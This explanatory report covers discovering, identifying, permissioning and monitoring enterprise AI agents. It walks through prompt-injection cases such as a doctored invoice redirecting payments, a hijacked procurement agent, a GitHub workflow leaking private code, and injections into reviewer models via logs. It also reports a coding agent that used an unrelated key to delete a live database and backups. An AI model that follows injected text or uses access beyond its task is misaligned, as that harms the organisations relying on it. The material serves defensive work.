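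Suppose 200 agents are running, and two searches find 60 and 50 of them. If the searches are independent, they would have about 60 x 50 / 200 = 15 agents in common. If both are more likely to find conspicuous agents, the overlap might be 30 instead, and the estimated total would be 60 x 50 / 30 = 100, half the true number. Correlated sources inflate the overlap, which makes the estimate too low.

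The estimate can also be too high. A scan of laptops and a query of cloud accounts look in different places, so they may find few of the same agents even if each search is thorough. If one agent appears under two names, the analyst will count it twice and miss an overlap, which also raises the estimate. Agents that start or stop between the searches reduce the overlap too, so the searches should cover the same period.

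Even if the sources were truly independent, chance alone would give the estimate of 100 in this example a 95% range of roughly 84 to 115. Most of an organisation's sources are more likely to record officially installed agents than others, so 100 is better read as a likely minimum. An organisation can test a search directly by starting a few harmless agents in different places, without telling the people who run the search, and counting how many they find.

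### What two surveys found

Two surveys from 2026 give a rough idea of how common unknown agents and poor visibility are. A security vendor paid for each.

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 82% of enterprises had discovered at least one AI agent or automated workflow in the previous year that security or IT staff had not known about, and 41% had done so more than once. The Alliance's April announcement said that 82% had unknown agents in their environments, but the survey counted discoveries. The figure therefore includes organisations that found one agent and registered it the same day, and excludes any that never looked. Respondents most often found these agents in internal automation and scripting (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%).

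Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports on 418 online survey responses, collected in January 2026 from IT and security professionals at organisations of various sizes. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the alliance's analysts interpreted the results. The analysts thought that the 68% of respondents reporting high confidence in their visibility contradicted the figure for unknown agents. The two figures are compatible, though, because an organisation with good discovery tools will find more unknown agents. It is harder to explain away the finding that only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully.

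The research firm Market Connections conducted the second survey in May 2026, with sponsorship from Netskope. It covered 275 IT and security leaders in US federal civilian and defence agencies. Of these, 24% reported high or complete visibility into AI activity that passes through APIs, the main channel through which agents act. Kovalsky presents the results as percentages of agencies, but the respondents were individuals, and several may work at the same agency. Market Connections and GovExec's *From Policy to Practice* describes the same 24% as having "real visibility", which makes lower ratings sound like no visibility.

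Surveys like these can show that a problem is familiar to many people in the field. They are weak evidence for a precise rate, because affected people may be more willing to answer and nobody checks respondents' ratings of their own visibility. Sponsors also gain from alarming results. Results can vary widely with the wording and sample. The Token Security survey put the share of organisations with an agent-related incident in the past year at 65%. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which a different vendor paid for, put it at 47% in the same month. An organisation has to search its own systems to learn its own number.

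### Component lists

A software bill of materials is a detailed list of the components in a piece of software. TechInformed, citing CISA's 2025 guidance, explains that organisations use these lists to identify vulnerabilities and assess risk. If someone discovers a flaw in a connector that links agents to email, a company can search its lists for every agent that contains the connector. A supplier's list may also show that a product nobody had thought of as AI contains a language model.

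The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend asking for these lists when buying agents, and keeping a register of third-party components. They also explain that a list can go out of date because tools and agents may load new packages while they run. Attackers may publish a malicious tool under a name close to that of a legitimate one, so each entry needs to identify the exact source and version. Suppliers may not provide enough detail, and Rao and colleagues name poor sharing of information about model components as a problem across every kind of monitoring.

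A list of an AI system's components does not show what the system can access or do. Two copies of the same agent can have identical component lists even though one can only read invoices and the other can pay them.

### Identifiers and registries

Agents are easier to discover when each has an identifier that others can check. An agent identifier is a unique label for an agent or for one run of it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes using identifiers to link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the organisation that deployed it. A user account shared by several agents doesn't show which of them acted.

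Chan and colleagues propose a separate identifier for each instance, which is roughly one chat session. One part would identify the system and the other the instance, so the invoice agent's morning run might be "invoice-agent-3:0481" and its afternoon run "invoice-agent-3:0482". If the morning run started a subagent, the subagent's record would link to 0481. In their hypothetical example, police investigating scam calls follow such links from several calling agents back to the agent and user that started them. Internet address records might lead to the same person, so Chan and colleagues claim only that identifiers could save time.

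An identifier is useful as evidence only if it is hard to forge. The recipient needs to know that nobody changed it on the way, that its claimed author issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Encryption in transit and digital signatures help with the first two. For the third, software has to bind the identifier to the agent's output, or an attacker could attach a genuine identifier to a different agent. Even then, the issuer may have entered the wrong details. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers can steal identifiers.

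A local identifier is enough for an agent that works inside one company, but an agent that deals with other organisations needs a global identifier that they can look up. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests mapping each global identifier to a local one so that the agent's home organisation can confirm that the agent exists.

A trusted registry lists the agent identifiers that an organisation accepts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, linking each identity to authorised roles, regularly comparing the registry with the live agents, and refusing access to any agent or key that is not listed. This gives people a reason to register their agents, because unlisted agents cannot use services that check the registry. However, these checks do not stop an agent that uses an employee's login.

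Public registries help an agent or its user find and authenticate other agents, but owners can choose not to list theirs, so a registry cannot provide a complete list of agents. The Agent Name Service is a proposed directory for looking up agents, modelled on the system that turns website names into network addresses. The NANDA Index would link each agent to a signed description of itself. *AgentHub* (2025) mentions a similar catalogue for MCP tools. *TessIndex* (2026), which proposes a rival design, argues that NANDA does not fully specify a record of who owns an agent, which is often the first thing an investigator needs.

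### The privacy objection

Identifiers that help investigators can also expose users. A random identifier reveals nothing by itself, but Chan and colleagues point out that the times and details of an agent's activity may be enough to work out whose agent it is. If the deployer keeps a table linking identifiers to user accounts, attackers could steal it and governments could demand it. Businesses could track an agent from site to site, as they track people with browser cookies, and learn its user's preferences. They could also rank users by past behaviour and unfairly refuse service to some.

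The risk depends on how much information is attached to the identifier and who can read it. Chan and colleagues suggest showing different details to different parties and including a user's identity only when the stakes are high. They recommend limited experiments, mainly with agents that move money or contact people, and would still let agents without identifiers use online services.

That seems to conflict with the six agencies' advice to refuse any unlisted agent, but the settings differ. A company can reasonably refuse unknown agents on its own payment system, while a rule that every agent on the internet must identify itself would affect people who have done nothing wrong. Privacy still matters inside the company, because a log of each employee's agents is also a detailed record of their work. The company can reduce the intrusion by keeping the table of names separate from the activity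 log and opening the table only for an investigation.

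## Limiting credentials and permissions

After a service identifies the agent calling it, it must still decide what the agent may do. Least privilege means granting only the access a task needs, and only for as long as necessary. Unlike a log, least privilege can prevent harm that nobody is watching for. If the invoice agent doesn't have permission to change suppliers' bank details, hidden instructions in an invoice cannot grant that permission. Narrow permissions also make misuse easier to notice, as the next section explains.

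Identity, authentication, authorisation and delegation are easy to confuse. The invoice agent's identity is its entry in the company's directory, such as invoice-agent-3. Authentication is proof that a caller is invoice-agent-3, usually through a secret key. Authorisation is the decision about whether invoice-agent-3 may make a particular payment. Delegation is when a person gives the agent some of their authority, and the agent acts for them under its own identity. Better authentication helps against a thief with a copied password, but the genuine agent can still misuse permissions that are too broad.

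### One payment, from request to log entry

Suppose Maya, a clerk in accounts payable, asks the agent to pay an invoice for £4,200. In a well-controlled system, the payment might go like this:

1. The agent's software proves to the identity service that it is invoice-agent-3. It also presents a token from Maya's login. A token is a piece of data, usually signed, that carries identity or permission.
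2. The policy decision point, the component that decides whether to allow each request, applies the company's rules. May Maya authorise a payment of this size? May this agent make payments for her? Does the invoice match a purchase order? The component logs its decision.
3. If the answer is yes, the identity service issues a new token. It works only at the payments service, for £4,200, to one bank account, for one minute.
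4. The agent sends the payment request and the token to the gateway. The gateway checks that they match and forwards the request to the bank.
5. The gateway logs the time, Maya's identity, the agent's identity, the amount, the account and the result.

If hidden text in the invoice leads the agent to request £14,200, which is over its £10,000 limit, the policy decision point rejects the request, the identity service issues no token, and the log records the refusal. If the agent gets a token for the right account but then tries to pay a different one, the gateway rejects the payment.

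This works only if the account number in the token comes from the company's supplier records. If the agent copies it from a fraudulent invoice, the token will authorise a payment to the fraudster.

The exchange of tokens follows an internet standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. It describes a request that contains one token for the user and another for the party acting on the user's behalf. The standard distinguishes delegation, in which the agent receives a token that identifies both Maya and the agent, from impersonation, in which the token identifies only Maya. Under impersonation, services cannot tell the agent from Maya, and their logs will show that she made the payment.

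The standard lets organisations choose between the two. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal, says existing standards still provide no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across the common types of token. A company with agents from several suppliers may therefore find an agent's identity in some logs but not others.

Tokens can also be broader than anyone intended. Under the standard, a request for several permissions at several services is in effect a request for every permission at every service. Suppose the agent needs to read the mailbox, read the purchasing database and write to the payments service. A single token for reading and writing at all three would carry six rights, three of them unnecessary. One of these, write access to the purchasing database, would let the agent alter the purchase orders that the company checks its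 payments against. Using a separate token for each service, with only the permission needed there, avoids this.

### Zero trust

The checks above apply wherever the request comes from, even inside the company's own network. Security specialists call this approach zero trust, a term John Kindervag coined at the research firm Forrester. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's reference document on the subject, contrasts it with defences at the edge of a network, where anyone who gets in can reach a broad range of systems. It illustrates the problem with an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area then counts as trusted.

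A zero-trust system checks each request as close as possible to the resource. Its designers assume that an attacker is already on the network, so a request from the company's own server needs the same proof as one from outside. Access to one resource does not grant access to another. The system can also consider the time, the condition of the requesting device and the device's earlier behaviour when deciding whether to allow a request.

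These assumptions suit agents, because a hijacked agent is an attacker already inside. However, Rose and colleagues wrote before language-model agents were widely used, and their document is not consistently strict about how often to check access. Its definition refers to a decision on each request, but under one of its seven principles, access is granted for a session and the check may have happened "sometime recently". An agent could make hundreds of payments in one session. For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend the stricter practice of checking identity and authorisation at a central policy decision point for every request, with fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call.

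Organisations can build zero-trust systems with products already on sale, and NIST has worked with 24 collaborators on 19 example implementations. But zero-trust checks only establish who is making a request and whether the rules allow it, so they don't stop a correctly identified agent from making a permitted request for a bad reason.

### Four ways to give an agent access

The simplest arrangement is for several agents to share a key that lasts for months, but anyone who copies the key can use it. Keycard, which sells an alternative, says most teams connect agents through shared keys, inherited credentials or lasting grants of access, according to Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation*.

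A short-lived token expires after minutes or hours. Many are bearer tokens, which anyone holding them can use without further proof, so a stolen one works until it expires.

An agent with just-in-time grants has no access between tasks. Help Net Security's *1Password targets standing privileges with new access management capabilities* (2026) describes a commercial version from 1Password. The system creates a permission when someone requests it, limits it to the task and removes it afterwards. It automatically approves low-risk requests according to policy and sends riskier ones to a reviewer.

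A gateway can also hold the credential. The agent sends a request without it, and the gateway adds it before forwarding the request. 1Password (2026) announced a related design for personal agents in October. According to Biometric Update's *AI agent security adoption helps push 1Password past $500M ARR*, the agent asks to sign in to a service, the user approves on their own device, and 1Password fills in the password without exposing it to the model. These are the vendor's claims and need independent testing.

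Even if the password stays hidden, the agent can do whatever the account allows once it has signed in. Another version inserts the secret into a running program, which keeps it out of the model's prompts but protects it from the agent only if the agent cannot inspect the program.

| Design | What a thief gets | What a hijacked agent can do | What the log can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared long-lived key | Access until someone replaces the key | Anything the key allows, at any time | The key, but not which agent used it |
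| Short-lived token, renewable at will | Access until the token expires | The same as with a key of equal scope | The agent, if the token identifies it |
| Just-in-time grant | Access until the task ends | Anything the current grant allows, plus any new grant it can obtain | The request, approval and grant for each task |
| Secret held by the gateway | Nothing from the agent, which has no copy | Anything the gateway will forward | Every request through the gateway |

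Credential theft is common enough to justify the effort. 1Password cites Verizon's 2026 breach report, in which credential abuse appeared in 39% of breaches, more than any other action Verizon tracked. That figure covers all kinds of breaches, most of which probably didn't involve agents. Stolen credentials also played a part in the Hugging Face intrusion, which a later section describes.

### What a short lifetime protects against

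Compare a key that lasts 90 days with a token that lasts 15 minutes:

90 days x 24 hours x 60 minutes = 129,600 minutes

129,600 / 15 = 8,640

If a thief copies a 90-day key and a 15-minute token, each at a random moment in its life, the key will work for another 45 days on average and the token for another seven and a half minutes. That can still be long enough for a program to copy a database, but the thief cannot use the token to get back in later.

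If the agent can renew the token at will, though, 8,640 tokens in a row give it the same 90 days of access as the key. The short lifetime therefore does not limit misuse by the agent or by an outsider who has hijacked it, because the agent will keep renewing. The short lifetime does protect against a thief who has copied one token and cannot get another.

Renewal often depends on a longer-lived credential called a refresh token. Jones and colleagues expect that identity services typically won't issue a refresh token when they exchange one temporary credential for another. They make an exception for work that continues after the user's own credential has expired, such as an overnight job. In that case the company needs to guard the refresh token about as carefully as it would have guarded the 90-day key.

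To limit the agent itself, the company has to make credential renewal depend on something the agent can't control. Suppose the identity service issues a one-minute payment token only when the purchasing system contains an approved, unpaid invoice, and 40 such invoices arrive each day. The agent can then make payments during at most 40 of the day's 1,440 minutes, about 3%. More importantly, each token covers only one invoice. This safeguard fails if the agent can mark invoices as approved.

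### How common lasting access is

1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in late May and early June 2026. It found that 40% of developers give agents persistent access to systems or credentials, which 1Password defines as access that remains after the agent completes a task. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, the survey also found that agents reached data outside their approval at about four in ten organisations. Among developers who use agents, 33% said their company had had a breach or security incident tied to non-human identities with too much privilege.

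Like the sponsors of the earlier surveys, 1Password sells products for the problem it measured. The 40% is a share of developers, not of agents or companies. Some of those developers may run agents that work continuously and need lasting access. The term "non-human identities" also covers ordinary service accounts, so some of the incidents may not have involved AI.

One respondent described a major outage that began when an agent used an expired credential. Staff took a long time to find the cause because the company kept almost no records for non-human accounts. The incident supports keeping better records and warning someone before a credential expires, since an unexpected expiry can stop work that people depend on.

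### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The service that receives the deputy's request checks the deputy's permissions and, because they are sufficient, carries out the request.

In the six agencies' scenario described earlier, an attacker used a procurement agent to change contracts and approve payments. To reduce friction, the organisation had given the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviewed those permissions only when it first deployed the agent. Other agents came to rely on the procurement agent's output. Once inside the workflow, the attacker only had to send carefully worded requests, which the agent carried out with its own privileges.

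Stronger authentication would not have helped, because the agent making the requests was genuine, and neither would short-lived tokens if the agent could renew them.

Removing the agent's standing right to change contracts and approve payments stops the attack. The agent can still prepare payments, including fraudulent ones, but none is paid until a person gives the detailed approval described earlier. The agencies recommend both measures, minimum privileges for the agent and human approval before high-impact actions.

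A less restrictive remedy is to check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's. Let A be the set of actions the agent may take, and U the set of actions open to the person or program making the request. The system allows only actions in both sets:

allowed = A ∩ U

This rule is enough to stop the insider who asked an update agent to clean up the firewall logs. The agent had permission to delete them, but the insider did not, so the system would refuse the request.

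The rule also helps when several agents work in a chain. In an interview with PCQuest, Pankit Desai, chief executive of the security company Sequretek, describes workflows in which the first agents only pass on instructions and the last has the power to act. A request can therefore gain authority as it moves along the chain. If each agent passes on the original requester's identity, the last one can check the action against that person's permissions.

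But the rule fails if the system misidentifies the requester. The compromised tool's output might reach the procurement agent while the agent is working for a buyer authorized to approve payments. The system then treats the payment request as the buyer's, and it passes both checks. Prompt injection creates the same problem whenever the agent is working for someone with broad permissions, so high-impact actions also need separate approval.

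### Why permissions need checking at every call

In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without a thorough review and grants it broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on saved authorisation decisions, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. Because the system's agents are poorly separated, the attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

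A saved permission decision goes out of date when the facts behind it change. Suppose the invoice agent starts work at 09:00 and receives permission to make payments. At 11:00 the company suspends a supplier that it suspects of fraud, and at 11:05 the agent tries to pay that supplier. A system that checked permissions only at start-up will allow the payment, while one that checks them at each call will refuse it.

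Tokens can have the same weakness. Jones and colleagues explain that exchanging one token for another does not closely link the two, so cancelling the first does not necessarily cancel the second. If the company cancels Maya's login at 11:00, a token that the agent obtained at 10:59 may keep working until it expires. A one-minute token would expire almost immediately, but an eight-hour token could remain usable all day.

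Checking every call also makes the policy decision point a single point of failure. When it is unavailable, the gateway has to either refuse every request, which stops work, or allow every request unchecked. The agencies recommend fail-safe defaults, under which agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. That seems right for payments, where an hour's delay usually does little harm.

### Where least privilege is hard to apply

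Applying least privilege requires knowing in advance what access a task needs. Suppose a manager asks an agent to find out why supplier payments were late last quarter. The answer could be in the ledger, in emails, in a contract or in the accounts team's absence records. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference talk scheduled for November 2026 on NIST's next steps.

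The company could start by letting the agent read the ledger, then consider requests for more access as the work proceeds. It would record each request and end each grant of access when the task is done. But the agent's explanation of why it needs the absence records is a self-report. A reviewer who cannot verify it can still consider how much harm the access would do if the explanation were wrong. The agencies add that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and that designers or operators should decide which requests need human approval.

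Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, by an executive at the security vendor JumpCloud, describes a demonstration on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Security researchers manipulated an automated workflow into retrieving information from private projects and posting it in public comments. Such an agent may ordinarily need to read messages from strangers, read private code or post comments, but one that can do all three can leak private code to anyone who messages it.

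Reviewing permissions one by one will not reveal this. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three, too many for a person to examine. A simpler approach is to restrict combinations of broad types of access. For example, an agent that has read both private data and messages from outsiders could be barred from posting publicly until the task ends. The policy decision point would need to know what the agent had already read, and Booth and colleagues list tracking such data flows as a possible part of NIST's project. Such a rule would also block some legitimate work, such as a public reply to a bug report that draws on private code.

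Dividing the work between a reading agent and a posting agent helps only if the company restricts what passes between them. Otherwise the reading agent can hand over the private code and the posting agent can publish it.

Booth and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could combine facts a user is allowed to see into an answer the user has no right to see. For example, if a manager can see a team's total pay before and after one person joined, subtraction gives that person's salary.

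Other harmful actions fall entirely within the agent's permissions. The invoice agent is allowed to pay up to £10,000, so a £4,200 payment to a fraudulent supplier is within its limit. Desai points out that a manipulated agent can do something nobody intended without violating its permissions.

Limits can still reduce the damage. At £10,000 a payment, an agent that makes 40 payments a day could lose the company £400,000 in a day. If the company adds a daily limit of £50,000 and always discovers fraud within three days, the most it can lose is 3 x £50,000 = £150,000. Halving the time to discovery would reduce this maximum loss as much as halving the limit, without delaying any legitimate payments.

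### The cost of tight limits

If an agent has to ask for access to each new file, someone has to answer the requests, and the agent may save its users little work. Desai argues that people cannot realistically review every action when systems process hundreds of thousands of transactions. At ten seconds each, 100,000 approvals would take about 278 hours, or 35 eight-hour days.

Too many requests can also cause approval fatigue, in which people who see a long run of harmless requests begin to approve them without reading them. This makes the log weaker evidence, because it records careless and careful approvals the same way.

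Some organisations seem to be dropping human review before high-risk AI actions. ITPro reports that a quarter of organisations required it in a JumpCloud survey of 800 IT leaders in the UK and the US, down from 40% six months earlier. Fatigue may explain the drop, but firms may also have come to trust their agents more, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of firm.

The six agencies advise starting with little access and extending it in stages, while keeping human approval for actions where a mistake would be serious. They recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. For example, a person would have to approve deleting critical records but not looking up a purchase order.

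The invoice agent handles about 800 payments in a month of 20 working days. In the first month, Maya could approve all of them. If that goes well, the company could let the agent make payments under £500 on its own, but only to accounts it has paid before. If 680 payments qualify, Maya would have 120 left to approve, or about six a day, and could give each one proper attention. Changes to a supplier's bank details would always need approval, as the ITPro article also recommends.

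The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This reduces the workload of human reviewers, but agents that use the same model or read the same doctored invoice may make the same mistake.

A good first month is also limited evidence. Even if Maya found no bad payments among the 800, the usual 95% bound allows a true rate as high as about 3/800, or 0.4%, which would be three bad payments a month. This assumes that she caught every error and that future invoices will resemble past ones, which an attacker's invoice may not.

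Staged access can also fail if the stages only add permissions. The ITPro article warns that access granted for a pilot often remains in place in production, along with the original token. The agencies advise reducing autonomy and access after failures. A company can also set an expiry date on each stage, so that the agent returns to its earlier limits unless its owner renews the wider ones.

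## How continuous monitoring works

Even tight permissions leave room for misuse, because an agent allowed to pay suppliers can also pay a fraudster. Someone therefore has to keep watching how agents use their access. The NIST guide *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011) defines continuous monitoring as "maintaining ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities, and threats" to support decisions about risk. Software always collects data at intervals, so "continuous" here means that the intervals are short enough for the decisions that depend on the data.

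The guide predates AI agents, and some of its examples involve weekly or fortnightly checks. Agents can do serious damage much faster. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles ?* repeats the security vendor Delinea's account of an April 2026 incident at a company called PocketOS. A programming agent hit a credentials error in a test environment, found a key unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in nine seconds.

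A periodic audit reviews a past period. For example, a 2002 US law required federal agencies to assess their security controls at least once a year. An auditor has time to trace a difficult case, but by then the money or data may be long gone.

A dashboard of current activity is no help if nobody acts on what it shows. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* calls for organisations to analyse the output of monitoring and respond to it.

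### Collecting and joining records

Monitoring is a cycle with six stages: collect records, join them, detect suspicious activity, triage the alarms, respond, and learn from the results. Dempsey and colleagues also list six steps, but theirs begin with planning. Their steps are to define a strategy, establish a programme, implement it, analyse and report, respond, and then review and update.

Collection starts with the independent records described earlier, such as the gateway's log and the bank's ledger. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend logging every change to an agent's identity or privileges.

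The gateway, the purchasing database and the bank each record one part of a payment. To link these records, the company can create a task identifier when Maya asks for the payment and attach it to every later request, including those from subagents. Without this identifier, software has to match records by time and amount, which is unreliable when an agent makes several similar payments in a minute.

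Joining records by identity fails if an agent uses a person's account. Agents commonly do this, judging by the survey in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions*. Clubic reports that in Delinea's survey, discussed below, agents ran with the rights of the person who launched them in about half of cases.

Some violations are visible only when the records of separate steps are combined. Pathak and Jain (2026) give an example from an online shop in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a preprint about a system that monitors agents and blocks violations. An order agent passes a European customer's personal data to a shipping agent, which forwards it to an analytics agent in the United States. A check on the first transfer passes because the data has not yet left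 Europe. A check on the second also passes because nothing in that transfer shows that the data came from Europe. Software can detect the violation only by tracking the data across both transfers.

### Rules, thresholds and baselines

A fixed rule raises an alarm or blocks an action when a record meets a stated condition. For example, a company could flag any payment to an account added to its supplier list in the past day. Rules are fast, and staff can easily understand why one fired. However, they cover only the situations their writers anticipated, and they depend on correct data. A rule about personal data doesn't work if nothing marks the data as personal. In one of Pathak and Jain's tests, about 13 of 37 missed violations involved data that the software could not confidently classify as personal.

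A threshold is a limit on a quantity, such as 60 payments a day for an agent that usually makes 40. One fraudulent payment will not exceed it, but legitimate payments on a busy day at the end of the month might. Pathak and Jain tried to find missing log records by counting the records each agent produced. They caught only 71% of the omissions, because many agents legitimately work in bursts.

The right confidence threshold for intervening depends on what is at stake. Early versions of one monitoring system required the same level of confidence before acting on any suspected violation, whether it involved personal data or routine internal analysis. The system wrongly intervened in more than 6% of legitimate operations. Setting a separate threshold for each level of risk reduced this to 0.9%.

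A baseline describes an agent's normal behaviour, such as its working hours, the services it uses and the amounts it pays. Comparing new activity with a baseline can reveal misuse that no rule covers, such as the invoice agent opening the payroll database for the first time. But if someone was misusing the agent while the company recorded the baseline, the misuse will look normal. Legitimate changes can also raise alarms, and a new version of the model may suddenly change the agent's behaviour, which a later section discusses.

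The six agencies warn that an attacker who takes over a trusted agent's identity can evade detectors tuned to normal behaviour. If the invoice agent pays 40 suppliers a day, a fraudulent payment of an ordinary amount at an ordinary time will not stand out. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how to establish a baseline and how far behaviour should depart from it before someone investigates. Rao and colleagues list both questions as gaps in current practice.

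### Checks on sequences of actions

Actions that are harmless on their own can be suspicious in a particular order. The invoice agent should look up a purchase order before it pays, so a payment without a lookup deserves attention. A rule can cover this case, but a statistical model can learn less obvious patterns.

Pathak and Jain trained such a model on 8,000 ordinary sequences, which their software collected over 12 hours. An order agent, for instance, usually validates an order, routes it and confirms it. The model calculates how likely a new sequence is under normal operation, and the system raises an alarm if the likelihood is too low. The system detected 92.3% of omitted records, compared with 71% for the simple count. The omissions it missed mostly involved retries and fallback steps that were absent from the training data.

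These detectors can also produce many false alarms. Pathak and Jain set the limit at the 5th percentile of the training sequences' scores, so about one ordinary sequence in 20 would trigger an alarm if later work resembled the training data. The problem may be worse for agents that often find new ways to do the same task.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks like a working key but opens nothing, and no legitimate task requires it. The organisation leaves it where an intruder or a straying agent might find it, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. At PocketOS, a decoy beside the real key might have given a warning. But the deletion took only nine seconds, so the warning would have helped only if the agent had tried the decoy first and software had stopped it automatically.

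False alarms are rare because nobody has a good reason to use the key. Backup programs and security scanners may still read the file that contains it, so the alarm should go off when someone tries to log in with the key, not when the file is opened. An alarm doesn't establish intent. An agent might try every key it can find because its own has stopped working, but the organisation would still want to know about that.

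Decoys do not detect an agent misusing its own permissions. An invoice agent that pays a fraudster uses its normal credential and has no need to look for another. An intruder who recognises a decoy can also leave it alone, so a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nobody has broken in.

### A second AI model as reviewer

The organisation can also have a second AI model read the records and judge whether the agent's actions fit its task. The six agencies suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy before the first carries them out. A second model can assess things that are hard to cover with rules, such as whether the work described on an invoice matches the purchase order, but it is slower than rules. Pathak and Jain put the delay for one such design at 200 to 500 milliseconds per check, so the organisation may want to review only the agent's riskier actions this way.

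The agent and the reviewer may make the same mistakes. Suppose the invoice agent accepts 10% of fraudulent invoices in a test, and the reviewer, tested separately, also accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, both will accept:

0.10 x 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

But if the same invoices fool both models, 10% will still get past both, and the reviewer adds no protection. The overlap is likely to be large when the agent and reviewer use the same model. A model from another provider may help, though models trained on similar data can share weaknesses. The company can measure the overlap by giving both models the same test invoices and counting how many fool both.

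The reviewer also needs evidence from a source other than the agent. Advani's experiment showed that an agent's confident closing message can sway the models that judge its work. A reviewer that reads the bank's ledger instead has a better chance of noticing that the payment failed.

Another danger is that outsiders could hide instructions in text that often ends up in logs, such as email subjects, web searches and error messages. Instructions in a fraudulent invoice could redirect the agent that processes it, and then the model that reviews the agent's log.

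The logging protocol by He and Yu reduces this risk by keeping free text out of the main record. The reviewing model receives fixed fields, such as a status code or an amount, and a reference to the original text, which is stored separately. In each version of the protocol they tested, none of 50 attempted injections succeeded. With 50 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence, and attackers who study the protocol may do better.

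Some investigations require the original text, because a reviewer cannot tell from a status code alone whether an invoice is fraudulent. The company can limit the damage from a hijacked reviewer by giving it no tools except the ability to raise an alarm, and by never letting its approval cancel an alarm from another detector. An attacker who hijacks the reviewer can then suppress its warnings but can't use it to make payments or silence the rest of the monitoring.

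### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an organisation's agents carry out 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are misuse. A detector catches 95% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate actions. On an average day it produces:

true alarms = 0.95 x 10 = 9.5

false alarms = 0.001 x 999,990 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the alarms flag actual misuse (9.5 / 1,009.5 = 0.94%). The detector is accurate on individual actions, but legitimate actions outnumber misuse by about 100,000 to one. At ten minutes per alarm, checking the day's alarms takes 168 hours, a full working day for 21 people.

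A detector that caught all 10 cases would add only half a true alarm a day. Reducing false alarms matters far more. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.001%, or one in 105,000 legitimate actions.

Narrow permissions can also improve the ratio. Suppose only 2,000 of the day's calls can move money or change suppliers' bank details, and permissions confine all 10 cases of misuse to those calls. The organisation can then run the same detector on only those 2,000 calls.

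| | All actions | High-risk calls only |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Cases of misuse | 10 | 10 |
| True alarms | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 2 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 83% |

This calculation assumes that the detector has the same error rates on the 2,000 calls as on the full million, which may be too optimistic. Payments and changes to bank details vary more than routine lookups, so the detector might wrongly flag 2% of them instead of 0.1%. That would give about 40 false alarms, which is still manageable. In the worst case, all 1,000 of the original false alarms were among these calls, and checking fewer actions would save no work.

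The permissions also have to confine misuse to the high-risk class. If three of the 10 cases occur through a forgotten credential outside that class, the narrower search will miss them.

The organisation could also require two detectors to flag an action before raising an alert. If both had the error rates above and their errors were independent, they would flag about nine cases of misuse and one legitimate action a day. Real detectors rarely make independent errors, because an unusual but harmless action, such as an urgent payment at midnight, can trigger both. The organisation would have to measure how often both flag the same harmless action before relying on this method.

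### Deciding which alarms to investigate

Triage means deciding which alarms need attention, in what order and from whom. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in NIST's workshops said it was often unclear what the plan was once monitoring had found an anomaly. For the invoice agent, the plan could name who checks a suspicious payment, which records they need, and who is allowed to stop the agent if the checker is unavailable.

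Software can group alarms from the same task, so 30 alarms from one malfunctioning agent become one case. It can also attach the related records to the case. An analyst who receives the purchase order, the approval and the bank's entry together may be able to dismiss a false alarm in two minutes instead of ten.

An alarm's urgency depends on the possible harm as well as the likelihood that something is wrong. A 5% chance that an agent is deleting backups probably deserves attention before a 50% chance that it has read the wrong calendar. The six agencies advise prioritizing high-risk incidents, including those in which a safeguard has fired or a human reviewer has refused an action. A refusal means that the control worked once, but whoever redirected the agent may try again.

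### How quickly the organisation can respond

If an agent causes harm at a steady rate, the harm before someone contains it is:

harm = action rate x harm per action x (detection time + response time)

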